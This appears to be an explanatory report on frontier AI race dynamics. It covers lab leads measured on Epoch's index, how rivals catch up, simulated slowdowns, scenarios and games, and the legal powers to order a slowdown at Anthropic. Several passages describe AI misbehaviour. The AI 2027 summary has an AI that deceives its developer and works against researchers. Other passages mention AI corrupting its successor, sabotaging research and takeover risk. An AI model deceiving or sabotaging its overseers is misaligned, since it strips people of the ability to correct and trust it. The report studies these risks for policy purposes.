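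The lead between internal models may have been longer or shorter than the public lead of 352 days. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally six months before releasing it. If Anthropic also held Claude 3 Opus for six months, the internal lead was also 352 days. If Anthropic finished Opus only a month before release, the internal lead was almost 17 months. The public figure is also inexact because Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points above GPT-4, and the 90% intervals for the two models overlap almost entirely.

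GPT-4's year-long lead also came when models were improving more slowly. The best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, so a five-point gap equaled ten months of progress. At the 2026 pace, the same gap equals a little over four months. To lead by a year now, a company would have to be about 14 points ahead, nearly three times as far as OpenAI was.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, several Chinese developers and start-ups such as the French company Mistral AI all released new models during the year that GPT-4 led. This is evidence against a prediction from the theory of patent races, that followers give up when they fall far enough behind.

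### When the best model is not public

A public ranking can also put the wrong company first if the leader has not released its best models. Amodei said in October 2026 that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). He added that the company had probably given up a large part of "a several-month model lead". Between February and June, OpenAI held the record on Epoch's index.

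If the February models were as good as Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, they were about six points better than anything on the market, a lead of more than five months. This is an upper estimate, since Anthropic may have improved the models before June. OpenAI's releases also limit how large the lead could have been. GPT-5.5 Pro scored within a point of Fable 5. It was released on 23 April, at most twelve weeks after Anthropic first had the February models, and OpenAI must have finished it earlier. The claim of a lead depends on Amodei's word, and the scores are compatible with a lead of two or three months.

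Outsiders might learn more if companies published measurements of their internal progress. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released figures showing how its models' perplexity after pretraining had improved over time. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI invited other developers to publish the same figures and proposed the measure as a tool for pacing. However, it would cover only pretraining, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning.

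### Open-weight and Chinese models

The two leading companies are much closer to each other than to everyone else. The table shows the best model that each of the other developers had released by mid-August 2026, when Fable 5 held the record with 162.5. The fourth column converts the gap to Fable 5 into months at a rate of 14 points a year. The last column shows how long before each model's release a record-setting model had first matched or beaten its score.

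| Developer | Best model | Score | Gap to Fable 5 | Time behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 months | set the record itself |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 months | 4.9 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 months | 6.2 months |
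| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 months | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 months | 6.0 months |

The best Chinese models were level with those of Google, xAI and Meta. Google's position was probably better than these figures suggest, since Flash is its line of smaller, faster models and it had larger ones on the market by November. On these figures, if Anthropic had stopped alone in August, OpenAI would have caught up within a month. If both had stopped, the next developers would have needed four or five months to catch up.

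*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to May 2026. The open models were four months behind on average, compared with three in an analysis from October 2025. The average gap was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The measured lag was shorter because the best closed models had been improving unusually fast, with the record rising at about 21 points a year between October 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, 8 points take four and a half months.

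Other estimates are longer. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, puts the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, and Amodei has described such leads as "rarely more than 6-12 months". These figures conflict less than they seem to because they describe different things. Epoch's four months is an average over many skills, Amodei's range is a judgment about how large a lead can get, and the Institute's estimate covers only cyber tasks, where open models may be further behind than they are in general.

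The size of the gap also depends on the starting date. In October 2026 Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, but about four months after it made them generally available. Both figures are correct, but the eight-month figure is more relevant to a company deciding how long it can hold back a dangerous capability.

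A test of GLM-5.3 illustrates what a gap of this size means in practice. Epoch's researchers had the model study published security fixes for Firefox, a web browser, and build attacks that would work before users received the fixes. Bogaart and colleagues report that it broke into six recent versions in an offline test, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Google's Chrome, but a group using ChatGPT had produced a working attack on Chrome by October, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #190*. Anyone who could run GLM-5.3 could already attack a browser with over 200 million users, whatever American companies did with their lead.

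### How rivals catch up

Followers have the advantage of seeing what has worked for the leader. OpenAI released a reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek and Google released their own in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. Some of them may already have been working on such models, in which case OpenAI's release would have done less to speed them up. Published research spreads methods in more detail, including methods that make models safer. Amodei's hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety techniques depends on this sharing of research.

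Researchers carry knowledge that companies do not publish, so hiring them can help a company catch up. Meta is the clearest case. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 were almost 12 points behind the leader. Meta then built a new laboratory, whose new team began work that summer, and its first Muse Spark model was only 6 points behind in April 2026. Hiring cannot explain all of the improvement, because Meta also has very large sums to spend on compute.

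Distillation requires access to the leader's model. It brings a follower closer to that model but does little to help the follower surpass it. Developers can refuse suspicious customers, and Amodei says that Anthropic lost business by turning away companies under Chinese control. Such restrictions are hard to enforce against customers who hide their identity. In October 2026, Mowshowitz described a continuing fight over "massive fraudulent distillation", but he does not show how many months distillation has saved anyone.

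Theft could quickly end a developer's lead. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The thief would have the leader's current model but not necessarily the skill to build the next one. The evidence that people try to spy on AI companies is stronger than the evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Mowshowitz reports, for example, that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug in October 2026.

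Rivals can also advance by buying more compute. Broadcom, which produces Google's own AI chips, doubled its shipments of them within one quarter of 2026, measured in computing power. This is harder for Chinese developers because the United States restricts chip exports to China. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Smugglers get some chips into China despite the restrictions. Stewart (2026), in the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia.

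Followers can come close to the leader with much less compute. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. xAI used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Moonshot to train Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but the differences are so large that they would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong. A leader that buys more chips than everyone else therefore cannot count on staying ahead, and one that loses access to chips may not fall behind by much.

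### Whether a lead can feed itself

All of these forces shrink a lead, but recursive self-improvement could widen one if the company with the best model used it to do research faster than its rivals. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this estimate undermines Anthropic's conclusion that the new model had not crossed one of its risk thresholds for autonomous research.

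If AI makes a leader's research 1.9 times as fast, its lead grows only if rivals get a smaller speed-up. Suppose a rival's research goes 1.5 times as fast. Over six months the leader does 11.4 months of research at the old pace and the rival does 9, so the leader gains 2.4 months' worth of work. If the rival's models help it just as much, the leader gains nothing. The rival can often buy similar help, since a company that sells its best model for writing software sells it to people who build AI. The leader's particular advantage comes from models it keeps to itself. METR's estimate was for an internal Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5.2, though Mowshowitz describes the two as reasonably close in capability.

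It is disputed whether Anthropic had begun to pull away from its rivals in mid-2026. Amodei's account of a several-month lead, Anthropic's own benchmarks and Fable 5.1's advantage in software engineering all suggest that it had. But on Epoch's overall scores, the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI were within a point of each other from June to mid-August, and nobody set a new record. By 13 August the record was two points below Epoch's trend line. If one company had been accelerating away from the others, the record should have been above the line.

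Fable 5.2 reopened the question in November with a score of 174, about six points above the extrapolated trend. The score was close to the top of Epoch's 90% prediction range, so one that high would occur about one time in twenty even if the old trend still held. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but they call the result "just one data point". Several consecutive records above the trend, all from the same company, would be much stronger evidence that a lead can help a company pull further ahead.

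## Simulated slowdowns: forecasting models and role-playing games

How much a slowdown achieves depends on both the length of the company's lead and what it slows. Forecasters estimate the effect by simulating AI research with and without the slowdown and comparing when AI reaches a given level of capability. Other researchers write detailed scenarios or ask people to play the parts of companies and governments.

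The most detailed simulations come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its first essay, *AI 2027*, attracted a lot of attention among AI researchers, and US Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, until 2040. The group therefore wants a far longer slowdown than any company has offered, which may influence its judgment when it calls a company's own measures small.

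### How the simulation works

The simulation follows a leading developer whose progress depends on compute and research labour. Programmers, human or AI, use the compute to run experiments. Neither input can fully replace the other, so with ten times as many programmers and the same chips, the company runs more experiments, but far fewer than ten times as many. How much it learns from each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

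The company uses what it learns to make its software more efficient, so the same compute produces a more capable model. New chips also raise capability. The better models then write more of the code and later choose better experiments, a feedback process called recursive self-improvement. Progress accelerates if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach several milestones along this path. The earliest is an automated coder, which can do all of a company's programming. Two later ones matter most for the estimates of delay:

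- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is as good at AI research as the best humans and can do all of it without them.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

The predicted dates are very uncertain. When the group replaced its earlier model in December 2025, it moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic came a year later. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this speed-up is several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

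An estimated delay is somewhat more reliable than an estimated date, because it is the difference between two runs of the same simulation, so an error that shifts both runs by a year cancels out. But an error in how much AI speeds up research still affects the estimate, because it changes the effect of the slowdown itself.

### Why six weeks can cost only three days

In December 2026, Lifland used the simulation to assess the steps that Anthropic had just taken or recommended. Two weeks earlier, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) had given a rougher estimate of the effect of capping the share of compute that a company may spend on making its models more capable. The table combines both sets of results.

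| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late, other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | SAR | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | TED-AI | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | SAR | about 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months |
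| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

The intelligence explosion in the last row is the period of very rapid progress the group expects once AI does most AI research. The other figures are medians of wide ranges of outcomes.

The first result, though surprising, occurs because research continues during the six weeks. Researchers run experiments, find better training methods and improve the existing model with reinforcement learning. They may even have more chips available, because the postponed run isn't using them. When the run starts, it uses what they have learned, so it should produce a better model than it would have on the original schedule. If later runs stay on schedule, the company soon recovers most of the lost progress.

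The company does lose the new model's help with research for six weeks. If that model made research 6% faster, working without it for 42 days would set the company back about two and a half days. The 6% is only an illustration, but even if the model made research 50% faster, the company would lose 14 days, well short of six weeks.

Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates this delay. The delay would be much larger if each later training run also started six weeks late, or if the dangerous capability required a new base model and could not be reached through further work on the old one. It would also be larger if the company's researchers stopped work instead of moving to other projects.

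A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to every new model. Researchers who must wait 14 days are always working with the AI of two weeks ago. This causes almost no delay while models improve slowly, but more as they improve faster. For a short wait of w days, the accumulated delay is roughly w × ln(k), where k is the factor by which research has sped up since the rule began and ln is the natural logarithm. If research has become 2.7 times as fast, ln(k) is about 1, so a 14-day wait has caused a delay of about 14 days. If it has become 7.4 times as fast, ln(k) is about 2, and the delay is about 28 days.

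This approximation is far simpler than the group's simulation, but it shows why the same rule delays TED-AI more than SAR, which comes earlier, and why the result depends so heavily on how much AI speeds up research. With the same two speed-ups, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by two to three months and the second by four to six, a little more than Lifland's estimates. The approximation overstates the effect of long waits because the rule also slows the improvement of models, so a 90-day-old model is not as far behind as it would otherwise have been.

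Lifland's estimates for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposed legislation would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could use a series of small upgrades immediately. Anthropic's own 14-day rule also exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as that work and what counts as capability research. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment, but the estimates of two and four weeks depend on Anthropic keeping it until AI has automated the company's research.

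They also describe progress under the rule, which a rival might not follow. If only Anthropic waited, its lead over OpenAI would again limit how much time the world gained.

### Two ways to measure a delay

Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, while Lifland thinks it hardly matters. They can both be right because they are measuring different things. Six weeks gives Anthropic time to protect its weights and improve its alignment work before it trains a more capable model. The delay is also a real commercial risk, because the leading model on Epoch AI's index has typically been replaced after about seven weeks. A company that releases its next model six weeks late could therefore miss most of its time in the lead.

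Lifland asks when some AI will first be able to do serious harm. A company can sacrifice a lot of money and position and delay that date by only a few days, while a much smaller sacrifice might delay it more. He estimates that waiting 14 days after each model delays TED-AI about ten times as much as a single six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities.

The two men also disagree about how much delay is necessary. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risks very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and will therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments tried to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly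 as the United States could without losing. Someone who expects alignment to need only months of additional work has much more reason to value a six-week delay than someone who expects it to need years.

It also matters when a company takes its six weeks. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, an essay by the blogger felipecalerof, argues that nobody can time a pause precisely because nobody knows when the critical period will begin. A company that pauses and resumes before then may have no more time during the critical period, and possibly less. felipecalerof prefers limits that a regulator can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. A waiting period partly adjusts on its own, since it has more effect when progress is fast.

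### Waiting periods or limits on compute

A cap on research compute instead limits the share of its compute that a company can use for capability research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts by using 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for serving customers. After the cap cuts capability research to about 20%, the company uses 51% for serving customers and most of the rest for non-capability research and classifiers that detect misuse. Larsen and Dean's main estimate assumes a slightly stricter cap of 15%.

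A year's delay from such a cap is plausible on simple arithmetic. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% leaves the company with a little less than a quarter of its original research compute. If its total compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of the race, research compute will return to its original level after just over two doublings, or about 12 and a half months. The simulation includes other effects, so its agreement with this estimate may be partly luck. But under a fixed percentage cap, research compute still grows while the company keeps buying chips.

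AI Futures Project compared its proposed nine-month waiting period with minimum shares of compute for customers and safety. The waiting period allows faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The group considers later delays more valuable because models are then more dangerous and can do more of the safety research. The waiting period would also postpone the point at which AI could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

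The nine-month rule would also have little effect if AI did not speed up research very much. The group hopes this will make the rule acceptable to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is close.

Other assumptions can reverse the comparison. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments, and that automated researchers do not contribute separately. The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and finds that if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every four months would double every eight. Under these assumptions, a limit on chips would slow progress substantially, while a rule about which AI may assist researchers would achieve almost nothing. The paper acknowledges that its assumption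 about algorithms is contestable and that it rules out a "software-only singularity", a runaway acceleration without additional chips, which is close to what the AI Futures Project fears most.

Some historical evidence also suggests that researchers can make progress with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing resources used to develop 36 pretraining improvements that Meta and DeepSeek used in two of their models. He concluded that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Even a limit of eight advanced chips could have allowed about half of the improvements. However, the compute needed for the more compute-intensive ones was doubling each year, so a cap could have more effect in future than the average past case suggests. The study also covered only pretraining,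 whereas Larsen and Dean's cap would restrict final training runs and automated researchers as well as experiments.

Any of these rules would need someone to check compliance. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips, then publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They count work as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even when it also improves safety, and they admit the definition has many difficult edge cases. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period needs this kind of accounting, because a company could otherwise use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

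Verified figures would also help with the competitive problem. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms implies that restraint lasts longer when each can quickly see whether the other has abandoned it. Audited figures on research compute might provide that information, which release dates don't. Larsen and Dean hope that disclosure would let rivals trust a company that claims to be slowing down. They don't expect a year's delay to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to prepare a longer-lasting agreement.

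### The dispute over safety thresholds

A regulator could set capability thresholds instead of limiting inputs. It would let development continue until a model became dangerously capable, then block it unless the developer showed that its safeguards were adequate. Amodei favours giving governments this power over releases, training and internal deployment. Lifland would support the power, but thinks caps on research compute are a more promising way to control the pace of development, because the science of risk assessment is still too weak for thresholds to settle the difficult cases.

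The AI Futures Project was less sceptical in the summer of 2026, when it described risk limits, enforced by several independent assessors, as its best guess at the ideal system. A fixed cap on compute mostly delays the early stages of development, when models are least dangerous, whereas a risk limit would slow companies when the danger was greatest. It would also reward them for solving particular problems. A company that caught a model trying to corrupt its successor would have a reason to withdraw that model and fix the fault, and rivals might agree to use less efficient methods whose results were easier to understand.

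The group illustrated the idea with an example involving three American companies, which is where Gan got the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. In the example, risk limits could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. This works out at roughly 1% per company per month, which the group called enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight-hours. The percentages are guesses, but the example shows how strongly competition with China affects the group's view of what one country can achieve alone.

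Its objections to risk limits are mostly practical. Assessors would have to quantify a danger that nobody has measured, while companies pressed them for a favourable answer. A hostile government could use a subjective test to punish one company, which would be harder with a cap that applied equally to all. Low risk this month is also weak evidence that anyone is doing the long-term research that later models will require. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that regulators could write requirements for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game, and he doesn't exempt Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

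These problems are serious, but caps have similar ones. An auditor who can't judge whether a model is safe may also struggle to judge whether an experiment improves capability. But misjudging one experiment changes the total only slightly, while a wrong decision about a threshold could let a dangerous model through. Caps are therefore the safer choice while risk assessment is immature, although they also delay work that may be harmless.

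In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Governments would first specify when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous, and only a company that crossed that threshold would face incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. The proposal avoids slowing anyone before there is evidence of danger, and one of the group's criteria for good policy is that it not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Its weakness is that it depends on governments setting the right threshold in time. Fist and colleagues say their approach will be impossible to carry out without preparation, and they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

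### Scenarios in which a leader spends its lead

Simulations of research leave out most of the politics inside and around a company. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, tries to include it in a month-by-month story. In October 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is about two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Researchers find evidence that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against them, and a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings.

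In the ending where the committee chooses to slow down, OpenBrain first restricts the AI and brings in outside safety researchers. The researchers establish that the AI has been deceiving the company, so OpenBrain shuts it down and returns to an older model. OpenBrain then builds new models whose reasoning is in plain English, so that people can check it. These models become superintelligent in 2028, and the United States stays ahead.

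OpenBrain could not have slowed down safely with its two-month lead alone. The US president uses emergency powers to transfer most of the other leading American developers' compute to the company, which removes its domestic rivals and raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The slowdown also works because the researchers solve their technical problem within months. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not present this ending as a recommendation. In the other ending, the company continues racing and humanity loses control.

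Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the size of the lead an explicit assumption in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Each plan corresponds to a different level of willingness to act:

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, under a strong international agreement | perhaps 10 years |
| B | The US government, which makes protecting the American lead a priority | 1 to 3 years |
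| C | The leading company, without much government help | 2 to 9 months |
| D | 10 to 30 concerned employees at a company that is mostly unwilling | little or none |

Under Plan C, the company spends much of its lead on making its AI safe, with AI doing a large share of the research. Greenblatt's rough guess is that the risk of an AI takeover would be about 20% under this plan, compared with 45% under Plan D. These numbers are one researcher's judgment, but if they are roughly right, a willing company with a lead of only a few months could greatly reduce the risk. Under Plan D, the concerned employees have to concentrate on precautions undemanding enough for their employer to accept.

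Another company typically matches a record on Epoch's index in a little over three months, which is near the bottom of Plan C's range. But Greenblatt measures the lead over companies that are less willing to spend time on safety, so if the second-placed company is equally cautious, the lead that matters is over the third or fourth. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level, and both were four or five months ahead of everyone else. How much of that time either could use for safety therefore depended on whether it believed the other would slow down too.

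The one to three years of Plan B are longer than current estimates of the American lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months, but estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow America's path. It calls this spillover "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind one another.

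If drafting helps rivals that much, a slowdown could shrink the leader's lead by less than it would if rivals moved at a fixed speed. ChinaTalk concludes that American limits on compute or automated research would shrink the lead but not eliminate it, and that holding models back from release would probably preserve or even widen it. This applies only to rivals that depend on drafting. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI would still catch up, because it has its own chips, researchers and new methods.

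### Role-playing games and experiments

In a role-playing game, different people play each side and can surprise one another, unlike in the written scenarios, where one group decides what every side does. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a game that its facilitators had run 43 times over four years. Teams play governments and AI companies, choosing what to research, how much to invest in safety, and which deals or threats to make. Whether their research succeeds depends partly on dice rolls, and facilitators work out the consequences of actions that the rules don't cover.

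Races repeatedly caused instability in these games. Players often negotiated international agreements, which then came under strain, and good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between rivals. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because a team that could steal a competitor's technology did not have to develop it. Companies and governments found it hard to reconcile their interests, so a company that wanted to slow down could not assume that its government would support it.

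The findings rest on the facilitators' experience of the games, so they identify recurring patterns but do not give a reliable rate at which racing wins. The game's design also influences how people play. Players start from the premise that transformative AI is possible, face identifiable rivals, play for only a few hours, and do not risk their real jobs, money or friendships. A player who races may be responding to the rules or may find racing more fun.

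Such games are better at exposing flaws in a plan. If a team agrees to slow down and then discovers that it can't check whether its rival has complied, it has found a real gap, even though the setting is invented. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises. But when the same group runs the exercises and writes the scenario, agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is realistic.

Economists have also studied research races in laboratory experiments, where they can vary one condition at a time and pay participants according to their results. In *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) had participants invest repeatedly in an uncertain race with several prizes. Theory predicted that small changes in the set-up would decide whether competition continued or one side became an established leader, but participants were much less sensitive to those changes.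 They invested most when the race was close, and in most versions of the game one side gained a lasting lead.

That supports the idea from patent race theory that a large lead discourages followers. It is compatible with Fernández Domingos and Han's finding about followers and risk, which concerns how carefully people proceed rather than how much they invest. The companies competing with GPT-4 did not give up, but they had investors or parent companies to pay for their research, while participants in a laboratory experiment have only the money they are given.

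## Who can order a slowdown: legal powers and the test of November 2023

In *AI 2027*, a committee decides whether to slow down. At a real developer, the chief executive would normally give the order, because they control budgets, the training schedule and release dates. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and whoever elects the directors can usually replace them. A slowdown therefore lasts only as long as the board and those who elect it accept it.

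A board may also want a slowdown that its chief executive opposes. It then has to find someone else to run the company and persuade the staff to stay.

### What the law lets directors do

Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI's for-profit company are all Delaware corporations. Delaware's courts follow the business judgment rule, under which judges presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. If a shareholder sues over a costly decision, judges will not consider whether it was wise unless the shareholder overcomes that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or barely looked at the facts.

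Suppose a board postpones a model by six months after a worrying report from its safety team, and the delay costs the company $10 billion in sales. A shareholder who sued over the lost money would probably lose. The directors could answer that an early release risked lawsuits, new regulation and a loss of customer trust, which are ordinary business reasons. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), the Delaware Supreme Court let Time's directors pursue their long-term plan even though a rival bidder was offering shareholders a large immediate profit.

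An ordinary company's directors have to connect a slowdown with the company's interests. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of Craigslist defended a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, as a way to protect the site's community-minded culture. A Delaware judge ruled against them, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation may not openly pursue a goal other than value for its shareholders. The board of Alphabet or Meta would be taking a legal risk if it announced that it was stopping research for humanity's sake whatever the loss to investors. It could avoid most of that risk by describing the same decision as protection against a disaster that would also ruin the company.

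Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more freedom. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet this duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and reach a result that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Anthropic has told investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Investors who bought shares after that warning would find it harder to argue that the company had misled them.

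The same statute protects directors who decide to go faster. It requires them to consider the public but does not specify how much weight to give it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this requirement, and they need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, according to Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic's IPO?*, so about 24,100 shares would have been enough at that price. A shareholder who thought the company was racing recklessly could sue, but judges would defer to the directors just as they would in a suit over a delay.

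Federal securities law allows a listed company to postpone a model, but not to tell investors that the model is on schedule after deciding to postpone it. A large slowdown would therefore be hard to keep secret, because it would probably change the revenue that investors expect.

SpaceX, the owner of xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas has since written a presumption in favour of directors, similar to Delaware's, into its statutes, and it lets listed companies bar some suits by shareholders who own less than 3%. Directors in either state who order a careful, well-documented delay face little risk from a court and a greater risk of being voted out.

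### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the staff

Anthropic calls its structure novel. It has five classes of shares, and most of the votes that matter belong to classes the public cannot buy.

| Class | Main holders | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | General matters, with one vote per share |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
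| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with the New York Times's, where a family trust holds special shares that elect most of the board. The comparison fits Class T well, but the newspaper's trust keeps one family in control of its business, whereas Anthropic created its trust to represent a public purpose.

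Day to day, Dario Amodei can order a slowdown himself. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. Under its safety policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. They can delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model. A committee of the board helps to oversee this work. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

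The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the directors who supervise Amodei. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. It is a purpose trust, which means its trustees serve a stated aim rather than a set of beneficiaries. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trustees to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The trustees would also receive advance notice of certain important decisions.

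The trustees cannot order a slowdown. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive. To slow the company against Amodei's wishes, they would have to elect directors who agreed with them, and those directors would then have to give the order and replace Amodei if he refused. Sharma adds that one of the trust's seats requires additional approval. If the trust's majority on the board is a single seat, the trustees may be unable to force a change without that approval.

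The trustees have a direct veto in one situation. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model mainly because other companies' models create much the same danger anyway, its safety policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report, according to Sharma. But this veto comes from a company policy, which is easier to rewrite than a charter.

The seven founders control almost everything else that shareholders vote on. They are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (his sister, who is president and chairs the board), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Nobody can outvote the group (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so any four founders can decide an ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree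 with him.

The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's personal holding at 1.6% of the total vote after the offering. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the vote. If they cannot reach a majority, perhaps because one has left and the rest split three against three, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A vote. Outside investors could then decide the result, although the founders hold more than a fifth of the Class A shares.

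Founder control can end. According to Libnanews' *Antropico*, the process starts once there have been only three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Ordinary shareholders then elect the directors the founders used to elect, while the trust keeps its majority. The board also divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. Investors who disliked a slowdown would still have trouble replacing the board quickly.

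### Whether the founders can overrule the trust

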